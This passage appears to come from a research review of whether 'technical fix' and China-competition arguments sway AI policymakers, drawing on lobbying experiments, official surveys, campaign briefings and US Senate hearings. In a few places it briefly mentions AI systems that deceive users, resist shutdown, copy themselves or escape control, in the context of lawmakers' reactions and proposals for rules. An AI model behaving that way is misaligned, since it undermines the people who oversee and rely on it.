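The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature and concerned funding for higher education. A college's lobbyist emailed a one-page research report to randomly chosen legislators in one year, then emailed and posted it the next year. Later, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed forecasts of economic benefits. All three experiments measured whether legislators tweeted support, and none found a detectable effect. After the lobbyist's two rounds, legislators who received no report in either year had supported the programmes 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those who received it in one year and 1.2% for those who received it in both. In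 the trade association's experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted support, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

Camp and colleagues caution that their lobbyists arrived late, when the bills were largely written, and that lobbying may have more effect while someone is still drafting a bill or deciding whether to hold a hearing. Public tweets would also miss anything a legislator did privately. They cite a contrasting experiment by Grose and co-authors, in which lobbying legislative staff raised their legislators' public support for an education item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member out for a meal. Because the difference came from the setting, the result fits the view that access can matter more than the argument.

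For AI, these experiments suggest that a company telling legislators that its safeguards are adequate, or that rules would help China, may persuade fewer of them than a trusted colleague making the same point. Zoe Lofgren's letter on SB 1047 had some of the features that worked in Zelizer's experiment, since it came from a fellow legislator with relevant committee experience and identified specific defects in a bill. But the letter was not part of a randomised experiment, and a governor's decision differs from a state legislator's choice about whether to cosponsor a bill. Because the messenger may affect the result, a study comparing technical arguments with competitive ones should have the same person deliver both.

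### Whether officials accept expert evidence

Technical arguments usually rely on expertise, so it matters whether officials change their minds when experts disagree with them. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented a national sample of state and local officials with established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the findings would sometimes please Republicans and sometimes Democrats. Officials moved towards the evidence, including when it was awkward for their own party. This held both when he compared officials who saw the evidence with those who did not, and when he compared the same officials before and after they saw it.

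In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's published code and reproduced his results almost perfectly. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the rerun didn't test whether a new group of officials would respond the same way.

The quality of the evidence seems to matter too. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (Good Authority, 2025), by Daniel Bergan and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors, council members and school board members. Each official saw either strong or weak evidence about two of four policies, such as rent control and cash assistance. For cash assistance, the strong evidence came from scholarly reviews of American programmes, and the weak evidence from a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence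 raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

The three technical-fix arguments would probably not meet this standard equally well. A developer making the present-safeguards claim can at least point to test results, if it is willing to publish them. The future-solution claim is a forecast about research that nobody has done yet, and Yann LeCun's comparison with turbojets is closer to the Birmingham news story than to a scholarly review. If officials judged AI as they judged cash assistance, the future-solution claim alone would persuade few of them.

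Officials may judge expert claims about AI differently from claims about familiar policies. A mayor can check a claim about rent control against what she knows of her own city. She has much less to go on when a famous scientist tells her that alignment is a solvable engineering problem, so she may simply trust the scientist. Lee's experiment tells us even less about how officials respond when an expert says the science is immature and good evidence doesn't exist, because it gave them established findings.

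### How large the missing experiment would need to be

None of these researchers compared a promise that alignment will be solved with a warning about China. To test this, a neutral organisation could send every office the same short description of a proposed law on frontier models. A randomly chosen control group would get only the description. A second random group would also read that many researchers expect to solve alignment in time, so binding rules can wait. A third would instead read that binding rules would let China take the lead. The organisation would then offer every office the same step, such as signing a letter asking for a delay, and count how many took it.

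A common rule of thumb gives the number of offices each group needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here n is the number of offices per group, p is the share of offices that take the step, averaged across the two groups being compared, and d is the difference between the two groups' shares. The 16 comes from the standards researchers usually use, a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

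Suppose that 10% of offices in the control group sign the letter and 13% sign after one of the messages. These rates are illustrative, but the 30% relative increase is similar to the one Schiff and Schiff found. The average rate, p, is then 0.115 and the difference, d, is 0.03, so each group needs 16 × 0.115 × 0.885/0.0009, or about 1,800 offices. Three groups would need about 5,400 offices, and the state legislatures have that many. Adding groups for the present-safeguards and immature-science claims would raise the total to about 9,000, which is more than the number of state legislators in the country.

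Other plausible assumptions make the experiment much harder:

| Comparison | Shares that sign | p | d | Offices needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message against the control | 13% and 10% | 0.115 | 0.03 | about 1,800 |
| The same relative effect when few offices sign | 2.6% and 2% | 0.023 | 0.006 | about 10,000 |
| One message against the other | 13% and 12% | 0.125 | 0.01 | 17,500 |

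The last row poses the biggest problem for comparing the two arguments. An experiment could be large enough to show that both messages beat the control but far too small to show which did more. The same caution applies to Schiff and Schiff's finding of a tie between competition and ethics. If they divided the offices evenly, each frame reached about 3,650. At the example's response rate, a comparison of that size would usually detect a gap of about two points but could miss a smaller one.

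Congress is too small for this method unless the effects are large. It has 535 voting members, so two groups would have about 267 offices each. With a baseline rate of 11.5%, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points, or nearly ten with three groups. Offices also talk to one another. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) found that legislators rely heavily on cues from close colleagues, and that briefings and cues together raise support by more than their separate effects combined. A message sent to one office could therefore reach a control office, which would make the measured effect too small.

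A survey experiment would need fewer people because it can use a finer scale than yes or no. For a seven-point rating of a bill, the formula becomes n ≈ 16s²/d², where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. If s were 2, detecting a difference of half a point would take 256 officials per group, not many more than Bergan and colleagues recruited in total. But officials who rate a bill on an anonymous form face no pressure from lobbyists, party leaders or voters. A sensible programme might test all the arguments by survey first, then test the two strongest in a field experiment with state legislators.

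### What officials say in surveys

Surveys without an experiment can't show which arguments changed officials' opinions, but they do show what those opinions are. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release.

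Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2022, officials were almost evenly split on whether AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad, but by 2023, 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good. Hatz and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT probably contributed to these changes, but they can't rule out other causes.

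Of these officials, 62% expected AI to be good for American innovation, which is part of the growth argument's premise, and 72% favoured regulation to make sure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Many evidently saw no contradiction in holding both views. But the survey did not make them choose between innovation and regulation, and an official who supports safety rules in general might drop a particular rule on hearing that a local employer would leave because of it.

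Respondents seem to have been less certain about rivalry with China. They answered "don't know" most often on questions about international affairs, with 26% unsure how AI would affect international conflicts and 24% unsure how it would affect the chance of a great power war. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of both regulation and subsidies for making advanced chips and AI hardware in the US. Support for building up American industry therefore did not go together with opposition to regulation, at least along party lines.

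Local officials' answers are limited evidence of how members of Congress or state legislators think. Most local officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one. They also face much less lobbying than a senator on a technology committee. Their answers are probably best read as the views of politically active people before the industry has given them much attention.

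*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states with case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It examines how an issue that had seemed bipartisan becomes partisan and describes four triggers that could cause this. This matters here because an argument has less influence once legislators take their position from their party. Schiff and Schiff found no difference between the parties' responses to their emails in 2021, but that might not hold for an issue on which party leaders have since taken sides.

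The survey's 129 respondents make up less than 2% of American state legislators, a small sample for estimating their opinion nationally. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way on an evenly divided question. Legislators who choose to answer a survey about AI may also know or care more about it than their colleagues, and the margin of error does not account for that difference.

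### Notes from a campaign group's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff have briefed many lawmakers and published accounts of the meetings. The staff were trying to win supporters, and there was no control group or neutral observer. But their accounts record the kind of private conversations that academic researchers seldom hear.

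*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers meetings with members of the UK's Parliament and its devolved legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Some lawmakers she met suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. Others found AI too unimpressive to worry about, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good. Some were defeatist and asked how a government that could not keep videos of suicides off the internet could control something as powerful as AI. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system.

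None of the objections García Martínez lists is that researchers will solve alignment in time. The closest to a technical-fix argument is faith in company boards. It resembles the claim about present safeguards, but it relies on directors, while that claim usually relies on tests.

That absence is only weak evidence that the future-solution claim has no influence. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and people who have never heard of the alignment problem are unlikely to predict that it will be solved. She warns that parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell visitors that they disagree. She was also writing advice for other campaigners, so she had reason to pick the objections that were most common or most instructive to answer.

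Her article does not discuss China. When she posted it on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia, a reader asked why, and she replied that China "does come up" in the conversations, but she did not say how often. In the same discussion she said that the Labour government was focusing on how AI could bring growth and improve public services, and that loss of control was not central to its message. This was her own view rather than a count of what members had told her, though several MPs and staff did mention that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

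In a second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), García Martínez reported that members' backgrounds, such as having studied computer science, worked on related legislation or had a child in the technology industry, shaped the meetings more than their parties did. She had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. Lawmakers were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist shutdown. One lawmaker interrupted her to ask what they could actually do about the problem. She again did not tally the objections.

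The people in these meetings had agreed to attend, and most were not ministers, so they do not represent everyone who decides AI policy. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), lgonza counted 314 ministerial meetings about AI at the UK's technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, none of them with ControlAI. The assessment comes from members of an allied group, who declared a conflict of interest. It also reports that about half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed later signed its statement in favour of binding rules. This shows that many lawmakers will publicly accept the case for regulation after hearing it from one side, though they might have answered differently if an opponent had spoken next.

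ControlAI has since taken its campaign abroad. Andrea (2026), writing for the group in March, put the total at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. ControlAI's page about its American work says that nobody should build superintelligence, including "foreign adversaries like China". This looks like a prepared reply to the competition argument, but we can't tell from it how many offices had raised that argument.

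With little extra work, the group could make its notes far more informative by having staff write down each objection before answering it, sort the objections into fixed categories and publish the totals by country and party. For example, if none of 140 lawmakers had said that researchers would solve alignment, a standard approximation (three divided by the number of meetings) would put the share who say so in similar meetings at no more than about 2%. Counting mentions of China in the same meetings would allow the first direct comparison of the two arguments in private conversation, although it would still measure what lawmakers say to campaigners rather than what changes their votes.

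## What witnesses and members say in US hearings

Congress publishes transcripts of most of its hearings, so anyone can check who made an argument and whether a member used it for or against a rule. Transcripts are less reliable evidence of what persuaded anyone, because committee leaders choose the witnesses, and witnesses and members know that voters, donors and colleagues may be watching.

### Three beliefs in six Senate hearings

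A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted passages from all six, usually about three lines long, into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators expressed too.

One belief expressed at the hearings is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but admitted that current systems could not do this. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, later listed both among AI's productive uses without the caveat. Leach argues that such promises make any harm seem worth accepting. But supporters of strict regulation also expect enormous benefits. Stuart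 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wants developers to prove that their systems are safe, told the subcommittee that AI with human-level abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

Another belief is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, because companies were in a gold rush. This argument holds that limits on AI would fail whether or not the technology is safe, so it doesn't depend on a technical fix. It doesn't rule out regulation either, since Blumenthal was complaining that the gold rush had no rules and hardly anyone to enforce the law.

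The remaining belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. In the industry's version, the government should therefore interfere little. This belief combines the competition and growth arguments. Dally asked senators to balance security concerns against preserving the US lead, and Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules that would not hinder innovation. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. That warning is hard to reconcile with the usual competition argument that China gains ground by regulating less.

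The three beliefs do not include a promise that researchers will solve alignment. Leach was looking for ideas that serve the industry or rest on faith in technological progress, so she had reason to notice such a promise, which makes its absence more informative. But she was the only coder, she developed the themes as she read, and she did not report how often each one appeared. She might also have filed a hopeful forecast about alignment under AI's benefits, and a claim that came up two or three times in 15 hours could easily have been absorbed into a broader theme. Establishing that no member made the claim would require searching every transcript for it.

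In Leach's account, industry witnesses set out these beliefs and senators took them up, but the order of events does not always fit. Booker used the genie image in the first hearing, before Dally testified in the third. Leach also quotes Senator Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, on AI's enormous potential. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Durbin said this in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken. In his next sentence, which Leach leaves out, he called the danger "profound, as well".

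Senators could still have picked up these ideas from companies before the hearing. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for "helping to guide what we're going to do" by meeting senators privately as well. The transcript does not include what they said in those meetings.

Leach's witness figures also need correcting. She writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but elsewhere she gives the total as 21, and her appendix lists 21 people. The appendix puts eight solely in the technology industry. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she classes as both academics and industry, gives ten, and adding three witnesses from the final hearing with past or partial industry ties gives 13. The industry's share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on who is counted as industry. The choice matters because Marcus and Bengio both argued for strong government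 oversight. Even on the narrowest count, technology companies supplied more witnesses than any other group.

### The forum on risk and alignment

In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with long-term risk and alignment, so it is one of the best places to look for technical-fix arguments. Fifteen outside experts took part, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of their written statements published by Schumer's office. Eight of those statements, from companies, investors, academics and policy groups, cover a wide range of positions.

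Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the boldest technical claim. Supporters of safety rules often point out that AI models are black boxes, meaning nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told senators that recent advances "have now solved this problem" and that public scrutiny of open-source code makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". This is a version of the present-safeguards claim, but it relies on a technical breakthrough, while OpenAI's version relied on company testing.

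Other participants contradicted him on the same day. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, described the insides of these systems as "largely impossible to understand". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose researchers study those insides, was more hopeful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in having solved the problem, but Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told senators that the task was very difficult and said only that the company was optimistic about it.

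Casado also warned that heavy regulation could hand AI leadership to China, and that licensing would help large companies push out start-ups. His statement combined a technical-fix argument with arguments about competition and growth.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, used a calculation to argue that fears of extinction are exaggerated. He broke the danger into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000 over a century. He gave less than 1 in 100 for other AI systems failing to stop it, and the same for its gaining the means to kill everyone:

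1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng offered this as an illustration and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each later one is estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turns one system against people may also affect the systems meant to stop it. Changing the second probability to 1/2 and the third to 1/10 raises the answer to 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher. Ng supported his first figure by saying that current AI is already very good at avoiding accidental harm, so that figure also depends on the present-safeguards claim.

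Despite his optimism, Ng supported some regulation. He favoured rules for risky uses of AI and wanted the law to require large platforms to share information with government agencies, academics and journalists. He opposed regulating models themselves, which he compared to regulating powerful electric motors instead of the machines that contain them.

The two leading developers were more cautious in their technical claims, and neither asked for a particular law. Kaplan presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. He called such policies a possible "prototype" for later regulation. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), OpenAI's Mądry described his team's plans to test for catastrophic risks and mentioned the company's voluntary commitments. He did not repeat the request for licensing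 that Altman had made in testimony seven months earlier.

Mądry did not mention Superalignment either, although OpenAI had announced it only five months earlier. If OpenAI had wanted to persuade senators that a solution was coming, a forum with "alignment" in its title was an obvious place to do it. He led a different team, which may explain the omission, but it still counts against the idea that the company was using the promise of a solution to hold off legislation.

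Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, came closer to claiming that the science is immature. She called research on safety and alignment "nascent", but used this to argue against a proposed international panel of AI scientists, which she thought might settle on a fragile consensus. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) proposed an institute to detect AI with general human-level abilities and warn the world if it appeared. Companies could take part voluntarily.

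The three participants most worried about losing control of AI wanted binding rules because they thought alignment was unsolved. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, asked that developers of potentially catastrophic systems demonstrate safety before full training and deployment, and that regulators have an off-switch. Russell proposed banning systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Bourgon asked for licences for frontier development and an international coalition to restrict access to advanced chips. The coalition was partly his answer to the competition argument, since it would let allied countries slow down without driving development to foreign competitors.

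Bengio and Russell added that rules would speed up safety research, because a company that had to show a model was safe before releasing it would have a strong reason to pay for the necessary research. On this view, waiting for researchers to solve alignment before regulating could delay the solution.

None of the eight participants argued in their statements that rules should be delayed because a technical solution was coming, though some hoped for technical progress and Casado claimed that it had already happened. Only Casado used rivalry with China as a reason to avoid regulation. These eight people don't represent everyone who lobbied the Senate, but their statements suggest that even at a meeting about alignment, opponents of rules relied on arguments other than a future technical solution.

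Senators who spoke about safety research also paired it with regulation. In July 2023, according to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, Blumenthal said he wanted a regulatory agency that would also fund research on countermeasures to AI that escapes control. When the December forum ended, Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that Congress should create and enforce guardrails and that the government should help make sure alignment research "happens here and happens quickly".

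The words "happens here" suggest that Schumer also had national leadership in mind. He had asked whether other countries would follow if the US adopted guardrails against highly advanced AI, raising as a question a central premise of the competition argument (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). At that afternoon's forum on national security, he announced that he would begin with innovation and competition with the Chinese government (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*). *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer 2023) lists as the first point of agreement that American leadership in AI could strengthen national security. The same senators discussed guardrails in the morning and competition in the afternoon, largely because the organisers had given each subject its own session.

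### What the Senate roadmap took up

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and three other senators, published a roadmap for Senate committees rather than a bill. Most of its recommendations encouraged committees to consider, explore or develop something.

The group's most concrete request was for federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed this figure before the forums took place. Schmidt also attended the first forum, but the senators could have taken the figure from his commission's report.

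On safety, the group urged companies to test their models and not to release any that failed industry standards. It asked committees to work out when it would be justified to require an evaluation before release, but did not itself recommend compulsory tests. The roadmap left out Bengio and Russell's proposal that developers carry the burden of proving safety. It supported funding for the federal AI Safety Institute and legislation to advance research on AI risks, but its recommendations did not name alignment research, which Schumer had called "key" five months earlier.

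Some of this resembles the immature-science claim. The senators noted how uncertain human-level AI was and asked committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and then base a policy on that analysis. But they did not think poor tests were reason enough to wait. They suggested that committees look for interim substitutes where tests could not measure a model's abilities directly.

The four senators also did not adopt Casado's claim about black boxes in their recommendations. In the roadmap, they treat the opacity of some AI systems as a continuing problem and warn that it may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. They also seek funding for research on explaining AI decisions.

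Casado's other arguments had more in common with the final roadmap, which repeatedly stresses innovation and American leadership. He also had access outside the forum to one of its authors, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. In March 2024, two months before the roadmap appeared, Young joined him on stage at an Andreessen Horowitz event. *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024) is their published conversation about open innovation and staying ahead. This is evidence of a relationship, but Young may already have agreed with him.

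The roadmap also cited Chinese competition as a reason to finish a federal framework for self-driving vehicles. It contrasted American freedom with Chinese practice to support its proposal to consider a ban on AI for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour.

### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman's two appearances before Senate committees illustrate how much the debate had changed. On 16 May 2023 he told the Judiciary subcommittee that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. He then went beyond the present-safeguards claim, saying that government intervention would be "critical" for more powerful models, and suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability.

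He also said that US leadership was critical if powerful AI was to reflect democratic values. He treated American strength as a reason to think regulation could work, rather than presenting regulation as a threat to US leadership. He told Durbin that American power over AI companies and the chip supply could help the US set international standards, much as countries had done for nuclear energy.

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how much a European-style system of government approval would harm the US in the race to lead AI, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Altman wanted one light-touch federal framework and said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of state rules.

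Altman volunteered a case for government approval and later endorsed Senator Cruz's case against it. A licence is a form of prior approval, so the two positions are difficult to reconcile, even though Altman could argue that he had proposed licences only for the most capable models and that Cruz was asking about a much heavier system.

The table below sorts the main arguments from the two hearings by type and by the use a member made of the same point.

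| Year | Argument and witness | Type | Use by a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI tests its models thoroughly before release (Altman) | Close to the present-safeguards claim, but with a request for rules | For rules: Blumenthal wanted to make testing compulsory |
| 2023 | Government should consider licensing the most capable models (Altman) | Case for regulation | For rules: Durbin welcomed companies that asked for regulation |
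| 2023 | Rules should cover specific uses so that they don't hinder innovation (Montgomery) | Growth argument for narrower rules | For rules: Durbin took up her phrase "precision regulation" |
| 2023 | Nobody can guarantee that current systems are safe (Marcus) | Reply to the present-safeguards claim | For rules: Blumenthal repeated his phrase "perfect storm" |
| 2023 | US leadership is needed to protect democratic values (Altman) | Premise of the competition argument | For rules: Blumenthal said safeguards would help the US to lead |
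| 2025 | European-style approval would be disastrous (Altman) | Competition argument | Against rules: Cruz had put the argument in his question |
| 2025 | Other countries will fill the gap if the US restricts its products (Michael Intrator of CoreWeave) | Competition argument about exports | For shared rules: Maria Cantwell wanted democracies to set export standards |

In 2023 senators found support for regulation even in arguments that companies could have used against it. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He also thought Congress had been wrong to let online platforms grow with little liability. That experience seems to have made him less receptive to the claim that early rules would damage a young industry.

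The table can't show that the witnesses persuaded anyone. Blumenthal called for compulsory testing and described safeguards as a way to lead the world before Altman spoke. Two years later Cruz made the competition argument himself and asked Altman to confirm it, so Altman's answer is poor evidence that he changed Cruz's mind. A famous executive's agreement was still useful to Cruz, who wanted to override state AI laws and soon took part in the fight over a federal moratorium.

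OpenAI had its own reasons to change its position. It had already opposed California's SB 1047, it faced a growing number of state bills, and Republicans now controlled the Senate. The company may have changed its public position less because of the competition argument than because of the new majority's preferences, but the hearing record is consistent with either explanation.

Much of the talk of competition at the 2025 hearing was about trade rather than safety rules. According to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2025), Intrator, whose company rents out computing power for AI, argued that restricting US products would leave a vacuum for other countries to fill. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, wanted allies to have access to American technology with appropriate controls. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said President Trump's tariffs were creating adversaries when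 the country needed a stronger supply chain. Restrictions on chip exports directly reduce American companies' sales, so Intrator and Su had a commercial reason to discuss them regardless of what Congress did about dangerous models.

### China as an argument for safeguards

Some members accepted that the US was in a race and concluded that it needed more regulation. In May 2023 Blumenthal said that Europe was ahead on social media rules and already working on an AI law, and that the US needed "to be in the lead" on regulation. Cruz, by contrast, talked in 2025 about winning the race by avoiding regulation.

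At a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, said that neither American nor Chinese systems should be released before people know they are safe. He was preparing a bill that would require the most advanced AI to be aligned with human values, rather than relying on the promise of a future solution.

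Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, questioned the idea of a race between two countries more directly. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the US, could endanger everyone. If so, beating China would not be enough to protect Americans. We can't infer from either member's remarks what the committee's Republican majority would have supported in a vote.

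Companies, too, have cited the race with China to ask for more government involvement. On 30 June 2026, an executive from the robot maker Boston Dynamics told a congressional committee that the US needed a national robotics strategy because of competition with China (Dress, 2026, *US robotics strategy needed to catch up to China, industry official says*). Companies that want federal support have as much reason to mention China as companies that want to avoid safety tests.

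## Counting arguments in posts, public comments and committee reports

Reading hearings closely shows how a senator used an argument, but not how common that argument was elsewhere. Counting lets researchers cover thousands or even millions of texts, follow an argument over several years and check whether one group's interest rises before another's, but they lose most of the context. A computer can easily find every text that mentions China, but it has much more trouble telling whether the writer wanted fewer rules or more.

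### Posts by the public and by Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million public posts on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used lists of keywords to sort the posts into frames. Words such as "economy" and "startup" marked the innovation frame, "privacy" and "bias" marked the ethics frame, and "China" and "arms race" marked the competition frame. A single keyword was enough to place a post in a frame, and a post could fall into several frames or none.

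Members of Congress used the innovation frame in 417 posts, the ethics frame in 413 and the competition frame in 187. The competition frame's share of their AI posts grew from almost none in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019, while the ethics frame's share grew from almost none to about half.

Schiff checked 1,000 congressional posts by hand and found that the keywords had caught 93% of the innovation posts, 87% of the ethics posts and 79% of the competition posts. Correcting for the missed posts, and for a few false matches, gives roughly 465 posts on ethics, 417 on innovation and 232 on competition. That puts ethics ahead of innovation, but competition is still third.

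To test who influenced whom, Schiff used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each group's activity from its own recent past and from the recent past of the other groups. In its simplest form, the equation for Congress is:

Cₜ = a + b·Cₜ₋₁ + c·Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of congressional posts about AI in week t, and Pₜ₋₁ is the number of public posts the week before. The constant a sets a base level, b measures how strongly congressional posts in one week predict those in the next, and eₜ is the part the equation doesn't predict. The most important number is c, which measures how many extra congressional posts each extra public post predicts the following week. If c were 0.0002, for example, 5,000 extra public posts last week would predict one extra congressional post this week. If it were zero, last week's public posts would not help predict this week's congressional posts.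 A second equation puts public posts on the left-hand side to test whether congressional posts predict them. In the full version, Schiff used changes in the number of posts, included the previous two weeks, and added New York Times articles as a third group.

In this model, public posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI. Schiff also ran a simpler comparison of posts within the same week. The table shows how much congressional posting rose when public posting rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

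| Frame | Public posts | Congressional posts | Rise in congressional posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress in paying attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethics. He warns against reading the results as causal, because the simpler models leave out other influences, such as a major event that caught everyone's attention.

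The word "leads" also calls for caution because most of the link seems to be within a single week, and weekly totals can't show who posted first. When Schiff looked only at public posts from one to three weeks earlier, the effects were small and not statistically significant. A same-week correlation is also equally strong in both directions, so it doesn't support Schiff's point that Congress seems to have little effect on the public (about 2%, against 22% in the other direction). The percentage is probably larger for Congress because its few weekly posts vary more relative to their average than the public's 31,000 do. The p-values for the two directions, 0.003 and 0.002, are almost the same.

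The ethics result is also uncertain, because an estimate of 13% with a p-value of 0.149 is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the effect for innovation. The people who used the #AI hashtag weren't typical of the public, and Schiff expects they were younger, more educated and more often male. His data end three years before ChatGPT, and he notes that talk of "AI safety" has grown since then.

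Members of Congress talked about rivalry more and more, with no sign that they were following the online public. Schiff suggests that they may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts, but companies or colleagues could also have influenced them. The keywords also don't show whether a post about China was for or against regulation.

A subject may be mentioned often without having much effect on policy. For his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) drew on a wider range of material, including federal policy documents. He found that the ethics of AI got a lot of attention, but that policymakers' treatment of it was partly superficial and that they folded it into their concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition.

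### Evidence sent to federal agencies

US agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite public comments, which they must consider before issuing the final rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the danger that well-funded participants gain an advantage in this process by submitting large amounts of technical material.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI, the public files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed duplicates and comments under two pages, which cut the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited.

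Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. They cited about four in a comment of average length. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

This counts against the idea that industry wins by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. It doesn't rule the idea out, because citations are only one sign of technical content. A company may give a regulator a lot of technical detail by describing its own unpublished tests, without citing anything. Companies can also rely partly on their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

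Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. More than half of all the self-citations came from 38 organisations, only ten of which were businesses. Universities had written 40% of the research articles they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the articles that businesses self-cited, 64% had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

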